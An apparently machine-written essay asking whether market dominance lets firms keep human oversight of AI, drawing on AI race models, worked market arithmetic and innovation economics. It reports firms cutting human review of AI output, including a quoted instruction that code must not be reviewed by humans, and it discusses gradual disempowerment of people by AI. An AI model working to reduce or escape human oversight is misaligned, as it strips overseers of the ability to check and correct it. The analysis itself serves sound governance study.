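# Does market concentration relieve the pressure to remove human oversight of AI?

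## The claim and what it assumes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people with the time, knowledge and authority to do so check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Oversight costs money and slows work down, so an organisation that pays for it may lose ground to a rival that does not. Some people see hope in market concentration, reasoning that a dominant firm or state has little to fear from rivals and so could keep checks that competitors in a crowded market would have to drop. Even if it could keep them, it might still choose not to.

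### What oversight consists of and why it costs so much

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support (both articles as published by the European Commission). The Article 14 duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article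 14*). Until then, organisations can largely choose how much of this oversight to pay for.

Human oversight requires more than putting a person in the process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a software workflow can include a person who sees too little, is brought in too late, has no practical way to check the work, or has no power to stop it.

Human oversight also varies in strength. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under heavy volume it becomes rubber-stamping. Watching for exceptions is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades, and aggregate review catches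 harm to an individual late. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that in-the-loop approval is the default today, and many expected to move to on-the-loop monitoring. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to remove the human step by step as confidence in the system grew, a reason that doesn't depend on competition.

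Oversight is expensive mostly because it takes people's attention. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps without detailed direction, produces plans, actions and text faster than its user can read them. Users who must approve one prompt after another stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue", and people who rely on automation for a long time gradually lose the skill that checking requires. An organisation that wants working oversight must therefore pay for hours of reading and for the training, rotation and practice that keep its readers competent.

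Evidence on the burden of human oversight is scattered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. Better tools can also reduce the burden. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of people checking an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual step-by-step display, and a redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. A study for the European Commission, written when the AI Act was still a proposal and summarised by DataGuidance, put the cost of compliance at roughly €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it. That estimate covers all the proposed requirements,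 not just human oversight, and excludes the cost of losing customers to faster rivals.

### Two decisions that the debate runs together

One decision, how carefully to develop AI systems, belongs to the companies that build them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that careful development requires testing systems during development, studying their social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon them. This takes money and time, and the developer may have to give up lucrative products. If being first brings a lasting advantage, the delay hurts the developer most. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be weak in AI, since latecomers can learn from the front-runner's spending and mistakes, in which case developers are less tempted to hurry.

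Any firm or agency that uses AI faces the other decision, which is whether people still approve what the system does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how human review declined at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review) they each completed. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%.

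He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, because the company did not start reversing more of its changes, but they warn that such signals miss defects and maintenance problems. Other firms have made it their policy to remove review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

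Relief from competitive pressure among AI developers does not carry over to the firms that buy their systems, or vice versa. If a single developer pulls far ahead and spends an extra six months on testing, the thousand accounting firms that buy its system compete with one another as hard as before, and each still has to decide whether a person signs off on the accounts. A water company with a local monopoly, by contrast, can keep requiring human approval even while the developers of the models it buys are racing each other.

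### The argument from competitive disadvantage

The best-known version of the worry concerns ordinary firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. In the economic part of the argument, AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm whose staff must check those decisions can act on them only as fast as the staff can check. Firms with strict human oversight therefore fall behind, possibly until they cannot compete, and eventually give way to firms that hand over control. Competition can produce this result even if nobody wants to remove people from the decisions.

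*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that competitors outpace those who refuse to rely on AI, and that people gradually lose control through small decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and give no example of a firm that kept its checks and failed. They also list forces other than rivalry: investors favour AI because it scales more easily than human labour, and firms stop training people for tasks they expect to automate. They say governments want to compete with other states, but also to make administration cheaper and tighten control, since an AI system that a ruler controls does not build its own power base or refuse an order on principle. A government with no foreign rivals would still have the last two motives.

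### How steep the pressure is

This argument leads easily to a case for dominance, because if rivals create the pressure, fewer or weaker rivals should reduce it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, offers a definition of competitive pressure that makes this inference easier to examine. He defines it as the slope of an actor's probability of winning as a function of its own investment in winning, with its rivals' investment held fixed. This means competitive pressure is how much the actor's chance of winning changes if it spends a little more on winning and a little less on anything else, including oversight.

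The slope is steep when the contestants are level and effort decides the result. It is flat when luck decides the result, or when an actor is so far ahead or behind that a little more effort changes nothing. On an S-shaped logistic curve, for example, the slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning. That product is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, at either a 95% or a 5% chance. An actor far behind therefore feels as little pressure as one equally far ahead, though the trailing actor may leave the contest.

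Dafoe argues that more intense competition drives some competitors out and leads the rest to put more into winning and less into everything else. This can happen even when only the competitors are at risk. For example, in an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize, people waste money trying to outbid each other. The problem is worse when outsiders are also at risk, because no competitor suffers all the harm its haste can cause.

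A front-runner faces less pressure to remove human oversight of AI when it is further ahead of the next competitor, which is not the same as being larger. A lead is how far ahead in time the front-runner is of the next competitor. Market concentration is how much of a market's sales, capability or resources a few firms hold. Slack is the money or time an actor can spend on things other than winning without losing its position.

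Market concentration, a technological lead, weak competitive pressure and slack often occur without one another. A firm with 90% of sales may have a rival only one month behind it in technology, so the market is highly concentrated but the firm has almost no lead. A market split evenly between two firms with the same technology is also very concentrated, yet those firms may push each other harder than twenty unequal firms would. A small company with a patient owner has slack without any market power, while a monopolist deep in debt may have very little slack.

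Askell and colleagues discuss the size of a company's lead and market concentration in separate footnotes, and suggest that they have opposite effects on the incentive to develop AI safely. A larger lead over second place in a continuing race gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. But a company that could shut out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop its systems responsibly, though it would still have some.

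### One market, worked through

A small example shows what each kind of firm can afford. AI performs a service, and buyers demand *Q* = 100 − *P* units of it at price *P*. A unit costs 50 to produce if a person approves it and 40 if nobody does, and buyers cannot tell the two apart.

With many identical firms, competition pushes the price down to cost. While all of them keep human approval, the cost and the price are both 50. Then one firm drops approval, which cuts its cost to 40, and it sells at 49 and makes 9 on each unit. The others follow, and the price falls to 40. A firm that still pays for approval must then lose 10 on each unit or leave the market.

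A monopolist chooses its own price. Its profit is (*P* − *c*)(100 − *P*), where *c* is the unit cost, and this is highest at *P* = (100 + *c*)/2.

| | Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms, all keep approval | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Many firms, all drop approval | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Monopolist keeps approval | 50 | 75 | 25 | 625 |
| Monopolist drops approval | 40 | 70 | 30 | 900 |

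The monopolist can keep approval and survive, but it gives up 275 in profit, a little under a third of what it could make. This is the most favourable form of the claim, and the arithmetic shows only that the monopolist can keep approval, not that it will, because it would gain the same 275 as soon as it removed the approvers.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. If buyers could recognise approved work and would pay 10 more for it, competing firms could keep approval too. Cheaper checking helps the monopolist far more than it helps the others. If better tools cut the cost of approval from 10 a unit to 2, the profit the monopolist gives up by keeping approval falls from 275 to 59, but a competing firm that keeps it still loses 2 on every unit and still has to leave the market. Real markets are rarely that exact, and a firm can usually survive a small cost disadvantage. If a newcomer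 could copy the service within a month and skip approval, the monopolist would have only a month's lead, because the newcomer could then sell at 49, a price at which the monopolist loses money on every approved unit.

### Four premises

The case for dominance as a protector of oversight needs all four of the following.

1. Rivals are the source of the pressure. The software company's target came from its own management, and He and colleagues set out to measure what followed it rather than why the officer chose it. Individual users loosen their grip too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code: new users let it run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Trust or boredom could explain that as well as competition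 does.

2. Dominance weakens the pressure. By Dafoe's definition it does so if it brings a lead that a little effort cannot close, which a large market share does not guarantee. Race models examine how the number of competitors and the distance between them change the incentive, and there is an older dispute in economics over how much a monopolist gains by innovating.

3. The dominant actor spends its slack on oversight. It might as easily spend it on dividends, expansion or a quiet life. Askell and colleagues expect a company that is certain to be first to invest in safety only as far as regulators, liability law and the market reward it for doing so, though they add that the people who run companies also care about more than profit.

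4. What dominance does otherwise does not outweigh the gain. In the example, buyers get 25 approved units at a price of 75, where competing firms that all kept approval would have sold them 50 at a price of 50. Higher prices may be the smaller part of the cost if the same concentration also takes influence over the economy and the state away from most people.

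## The case that fewer rivals make a safer race

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of companies racing to develop a powerful AI system, and several support the premise that dominance weakens competitive pressure. In a race model, each competitor trades speed against safety, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, where no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice. The modeller can then vary the number of competitors and compare the danger. These models concern how carefully developers work, not whether the firms that use AI keep people approving its actions, so they bear on human oversight only to the extent that human checks are among the precautions a hurried developer cuts.

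### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on talent and resources rather than on skipping precautions.

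A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and it values winning over losing at *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team with many rivals rarely wins, so its own shortcuts rarely affect the risk of disaster.

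This formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on this with a pledge by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing the race less bad for a firm, so the winner takes more care even though no firm has left.

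Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks and strong ones are careful. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the team in second place. Putting μ = 1 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

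| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everything | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, a race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know each other's capabilities. This is because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut corners.

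Under the formula Δ/*e*, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead relative to the enmity, not on its market share. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes full precautions, however many teams trail behind it. When everyone's capability is known, the number of teams matters only because having more teams makes a large lead less likely. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. In this model, a firm with 90% of sales would take very few precautions if a rival were one month behind.

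More teams add danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than shortcuts, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak and therefore reckless. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

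Armstrong and colleagues' model is weak on the question of dominance because it assumes that safety precautions only slow a team down. A single team with no rivals loses nothing by going slower, so in the model it takes full precautions. The monopolist in the worked market above could also have kept human approval, but it gained 275 by dropping it. The model leaves out this kind of saving, so its lone developer is careful by assumption.

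### What extra resources buy

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays the firm in reaching AGI.

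Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety. This is the most direct argument for consolidation in the race literature, because merging two firms would move existing resources from speed to safety.

They also find that when there are few enough firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI even after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Above a critical number, each firm expects AGI to leave it worse off but races anyway. Dziuda explained why in an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. She and her colleagues think this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology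 and ask for regulation while spending billions on it.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, also depends on the critical number. More resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than this, because each firm puts part of them into safety, but they make AGI more dangerous when there are more firms.

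This result implies that even a rich AI developer has slack for careful testing and human review only when it has few rivals. In a crowded race, a firm that stops spending on speed loses its position to rivals that keep spending on it. Dziuda therefore told UChicago Harris that policy could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room to work on both safety and new capability.

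Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, as can other measures such as regulating resources or having a cautious public developer join the race. Their critical number comes from a model, and nobody can use it to determine whether there are too many frontier developers today.

### How much danger a lab will accept to save a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race quantitatively, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research, whose share stays at 5%.

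Going slower gives a lab more time for safety research, but the lab also spends more months running dangerous systems. A year of safety research cuts the hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe, to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been at every later stage. Gan calls the net benefit "the value of a month", meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the whole period.

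A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if its value is at least

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which reflects that money now is worth more than money later. The sensitivity of the contest, *k*, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. The last term, *p*, is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the rest being what labs keep whoever wins.

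Gan derives this hurdle by asking what one lab loses and gains by arriving a month sooner. Suppose the value of a month is *V*. If one of *N* equal labs speeds up, the industry's total hazard rises by only *V*/*N*, because the other labs keep the same pace. The lab counts the danger to its own business and ignores the danger to everyone else's, which is the hazard externality. It gains *r* from getting its money sooner and *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* from taking some chance of the prize from its rivals. It stops speeding up when *V*/*N* equals *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle.

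In Gan's scenario, *r* is 0.25% a month and *k* is 7.5% a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize is three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, so *p* is one half when there are three labs. Their hurdle is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which means a lab will wait a month only if waiting cuts the total hazard by at least 0.083.

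| Number of labs | *Nr* | *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | Hurdle, per month | Share of computing power in capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

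The row for one lab comes from setting *N* to 1 in the formula. It matches Gan's result for labs under a common rule, a limit on research that binds all of them equally, so the same result does not require a single lab.

Removing a rival reduces risk much more when few labs remain. Going from four labs to three lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. An industry of two large labs is about as concentrated as real industries get, and in this scenario its risk is still above one half. Within the model, these numbers are good evidence for a sole developer, but much weaker evidence for concentration in the ordinary sense.

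The figures are also inputs to a scenario and the results that follow from them, and Gan says plainly that they are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *k* so that three racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The row for three labs was therefore an input to the model, which produced only the other rows.

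If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7% a month, and the gap in risk between racing labs and labs under a common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21. If the starting probability is below about 11.8%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *k* makes three labs choose the assumed speed. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or the dangerous period will be short, should put little weight on the exact figures. The direction of the effect is more robust, but it also depends on how the model counts danger.

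### When two rivals are worse than five

For the main results, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each new lab reduces the share that every existing lab contributes. One could equally assume that each lab's system carries its own fixed danger, so that each new lab adds to the total.

On that assumption, and with Gan's values, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs. It is 6.75% a month for two labs, 7.5% for three, 7.2% for four and 6.75% for five, so five labs face no more of this pressure than two. In Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs, total risk still rises with the number of labs because more systems can fail.

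Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals can be the worst number. In the model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology, for example how much to let an AI do independently. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond a critical level it destroys everyone, and no player knows where that level is.

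The player with the loosest limits alone determines whether a catastrophe happens. A stricter player gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same limits. Whether they loosen further depends on how likely a little more strength is to change who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0 for one player, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It falls beyond two players because a small advantage rarely decides the contest in a large field.

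Polborn and Gan seem to disagree about the worst number of rivals, but the two models agree once the size of the prize enters. Let *R* be the value of winning divided by what a catastrophe would take from a competitor that survives without winning. In Polborn's model and in Gan's version with a fixed danger per lab, the pressure from the contest varies with the number of rivals as

(*N* − 1)*R* / (*N*(*N* + *R*))

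This is largest when *N* is 1 + √(1 + *R*). If the prize is small compared with what a catastrophe would destroy, two is the worst number of rivals, as Polborn finds. With Gan's prize, which is three times the rest of a lab's value, the worst number is three. With a prize eight times the rest of a lab's value, it is four.

In all of these versions, a single developer faces no competitive pressure. They differ on whether going from five developers to two is an improvement, which matters because mergers and bankruptcies are far more likely to leave two survivors than one. A regulator who permitted mergers to make AI development safer could end up with the number of developers at which they behave most recklessly.

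Polborn also gives a reason to prefer fewer competitors. Only the competitor that values winning most affects the common level of restriction, because all the others have to match that competitor. A new entrant that is more eager to win than any existing competitor therefore loosens the restrictions for everyone. This effect does not appear in models that assume identical firms.

### Deploying too early or too late

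In the models so far, rivalry leads developers to hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that two rivals can also wait too long. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. If a firm releases now, use in the market reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if not. A firm that releases first also wins a larger share of the market.

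Choi and colleagues compare what the two firms do separately with what would maximise their joint profit. Three outcomes are possible, depending on the probability that the technology is unsafe:

- At a low probability, both firms may release although both would earn more by waiting. This is a race to the bottom.
- At a higher probability, a firm may hold back so that its rival takes the risk and reveals whether the technology is safe. Too few firms then release, and everyone learns more slowly.
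- At a very high probability, neither firm releases now, and a merged firm would make the same choice.

A race to the bottom is more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and when the firms' systems resemble each other. If similar systems are being developed and one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waited will face a rival with a head start. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute such races to "fear of missing out".

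Even two rivals may hold back for a time if they fear a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose technology becomes dangerous once it passes a safety threshold. The threshold rises steadily as safety research advances. Both firms pause when they are level and only a little above the threshold, but race when they are far above it. Faster safety research does not rule out the race, even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance their technology.

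The result from Choi and colleagues that matters most for dominance is that a monopolist releases its system at the right time for society only if two ratios are equal. The first is the harm the firm does not have to pay for, divided by the harm it does have to pay for. The second is the benefit to buyers beyond the price they pay, divided by the firm's profit.

The worked market from earlier shows how demanding this is. The monopolist that keeps human approval earns a profit of 625, and its buyers gain half as much, 312.5, beyond what they pay. To release at the right time, an AI developer with the same split between profit and buyers' benefit would have to bear exactly two thirds of the total harm, so that the harm it did not bear was half of the harm it did. A developer that bore less would release too early, even without competitors. One that bore all of the harm would release too late,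 because its buyers would keep part of the benefit.

No court could collect two thirds of the damage from a catastrophe if that sum exceeded everything the company owned, so the condition fails in the cases that worry people most. The lone developer in Gan's and Polborn's models is careful because a catastrophe would destroy what it values. That reason is weak when most of the harm falls on other people, and removing rivals does not strengthen it. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) reaches the related conclusion that races stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile.

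### What people did when they fell behind

Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, 2.4 units rather than 1 if the opponent played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

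The player who was ahead at the end received 100 units, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for choosing it in every round.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, also did not predict who would choose Unsafe. Many participants played Unsafe even when it could bring a 90% chance of losing everything.

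They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly.

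The effect of position is fragile, however. It was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance when Fernández Domingos and Han left out a control for each player's first-round move. It also depended on recent play. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of playing Unsafe again. The title of their paper overstates this evidence, and they describe these analyses as exploratory and the results as associations that need not be causal.

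Every race in the experiment had two players, so it offers evidence on how a lead changes behavior but not on whether more players would have made things worse. If people who run AI companies behave at all like these participants, a lead makes the front-runner more careful and the company behind it less so, and the front-runner then has to respond to a reckless rival. A dominant developer could count on relief from this pressure only if the others had no realistic hope of catching up.

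## Schumpeter, Arrow and the inverted U

The race models concern developers. For the far larger number of firms that only use AI, a more relevant source is the older debate in economics about whether competition or monopoly gives a firm more reason to adopt a cheaper way of working. Removing the people who approve an AI system's actions saves money, at least at first, so one can treat it as a cost-saving innovation and ask which firms gain most from it.

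Economists generally want firms to innovate, and they see a monopoly's slowness to cut costs as a fault. When the saving comes from removing human oversight, that slowness is an advantage, because the firm keeps its checks for longer. Economists developed the theory to explain patents and productivity, so applying it to oversight is an analogy, and in places a loose one.

### Who can pay for the change

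The standard complaint about monopoly is that it raises prices and reduces output. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter replied that this follows only if a monopolist uses the same methods as competing firms would. He argued, in passages reprinted in McCraw's *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (2008), that a dominant firm often has better methods, because it has stronger finances and puts better managers in charge of more of the industry. He thought a protected position was valuable more for the time it gives a firm to plan far ahead than for the high price it allows.

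Protection matters because a new method costs money before it saves any. Suppose that the profits in the worked example are yearly, and that a firm must spend 200 on building and testing a system before its AI can run without approval. If one of many competing firms spends the 200 and its rivals copy the result at once, the price falls to 40 and the firm never recovers its money. No firm goes first because each expects this to happen. The monopolist gains 275 a year and recovers the 200 in under nine months.

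Schumpeter's argument therefore counts against the idea that dominance protects oversight, since a dominant firm could spend its slack on the technology that replaces human approval instead of on the approval itself. This applies mainly where replacing people takes heavy investment, such as redesigning a whole process around AI agents, and hardly at all where a manager only has to switch off an approval prompt.

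The evidence on finance is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, review this literature and point out that a small firm with a profitable idea could borrow if financial markets worked well. They cite a study by Kang of all the cartels that American authorities prosecuted, which found more innovation while the cartels operated than after they were suppressed, and put this down to easier finance. They also cite Watzinger and colleagues, who found that innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T.

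McCraw warns against reading Schumpeter as a champion of big companies. Schumpeter thought innovation could come from almost anywhere, including a lone entrepreneur. Economists later tested a "Schumpeter hypothesis" that large firms innovate more than small ones, but Schumpeter never formulated it.

Schumpeter also doubted that many dominant firms are safe. He thought the competition that matters comes from new technology and new kinds of organisation, and threatens a firm's survival rather than its profit margin. Such competition "disciplines before it attacks", so a businessman who is alone in his field still feels that he is competing. In many cases, though not all, he will in the long run behave much as he would in a competitive market. Schumpeter thought that, outside public utilities, a firm could generally remain the only seller for decades only if it did not behave like a monopolist.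 If he was right, few firms keep a dominant share of sales while spending freely on checks that a newcomer would skip.

### The monopolist's existing profit

A firm's ability to afford an innovation is separate from how much it would gain from it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) found that the gain from a cost-cutting invention is always smaller for a monopolist whom no one can challenge than in a competitive industry.

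In the worked market, suppose that only one firm can save 10 a unit. If that firm has many rivals who still pay for approval, it can charge just below their price of 50. It then sells 50 units, makes 10 on each, and gains 500 a year. If the firm is instead a secure monopolist, its annual profit rises from 625 to 900, a gain of 275.

The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit only replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. When the saving is small, the difference comes almost entirely from output. The monopolist sells 25 units where competing firms would sell 50, so saving a penny a unit is worth half as much to it. When the saving is large, the old profit accounts for the difference. If dropping approval somehow cut the unit cost from 50 to nothing, the competing firm would gain 2,500 and the monopolist 1,875. The difference of 625 equals the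 monopolist's old profit.

Arrow's ranking is the best theoretical support for the idea that a dominant firm would keep human oversight when a competing firm would not. But the two firms choose differently only if dropping approval has a cost that does not grow with sales, such as damage to the firm's reputation. If that cost is 400 a year, the competing firm still drops approval and the monopolist does not. If the cost grows with sales, both firms make the same choice. They keep approval if each unapproved unit brings an expected 12 in compensation claims, and drop it if each brings 8.

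Arrow also defines monopoly narrowly, as a market that other firms cannot enter. He counts a temporary monopoly, which a newcomer with a better method could end, as closer to competition. In his analysis, a firm that dominates today because it was first with a new technology would therefore have the stronger incentive to innovate that he attributes to competitive firms.

### When an entrant could take the market

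The threat of entry can give a monopolist more reason to innovate than a potential entrant has. Griffith and Van Reenen trace this argument to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who in 1982 considered a monopolist and a potential entrant trying to obtain the same innovation. If the entrant obtains it, the two firms compete and together earn less profit than the monopolist would earn by obtaining it and keeping its monopoly. The monopolist is therefore willing to pay more for the innovation than the entrant is.

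Suppose entering the market in the worked example costs a little, so that a newcomer with no cost advantage stays out. An entrant with the saving can charge just under 50, take all the buyers and earn 500 a year before the cost of entry. The monopolist, which still pays for approval, then earns nothing. If the monopolist has the saving instead, it earns 900.

| | Yearly profit with the saving | Yearly profit without it | At stake |
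|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 900 | 625 | 275 |
| One firm among many | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Monopolist facing an entrant that would have the saving | 900 | 0 | 900 |

The two monopolists in the table have the same market share and the same profit today, but the threat of entry alone more than triples what a monopolist stands to lose by keeping human approval. The number of firms in a market therefore cannot show whether concentration has relieved the pressure to remove human oversight.

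Some evidence fits Gilbert and Newbery's account. In earlier research on British firms, Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen found that firms with a larger market share innovated more. An innovation raised a firm's stock-market value much more if the firm already had a large share, as one would expect if the innovation also protected the firm's existing position.

Other economists soon disputed how general the result was. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when success is uncertain, the monopolist patents the innovation less than half the time. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the argument depends on the assumption that firms cannot sell their patents. If they can, entrants who are better at research always win.

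These objections concern patents, but nobody can patent the decision to stop checking, so an entrant can run its AI without human approval whatever the monopolist does. The monopolist can still deter entry by matching the entrant's costs, because the entrant would then expect a price war at 40 and stay out. The figure of 900 therefore applies again, even without a patent.

A monopolist that could drop human approval within days of an entrant's arrival could keep its checks until then, because a potential entrant would expect the same price war as if the checks were already gone. A monopolist that needed a year to reorganise would have to start before anyone arrived.

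### When everyone can buy the same AI

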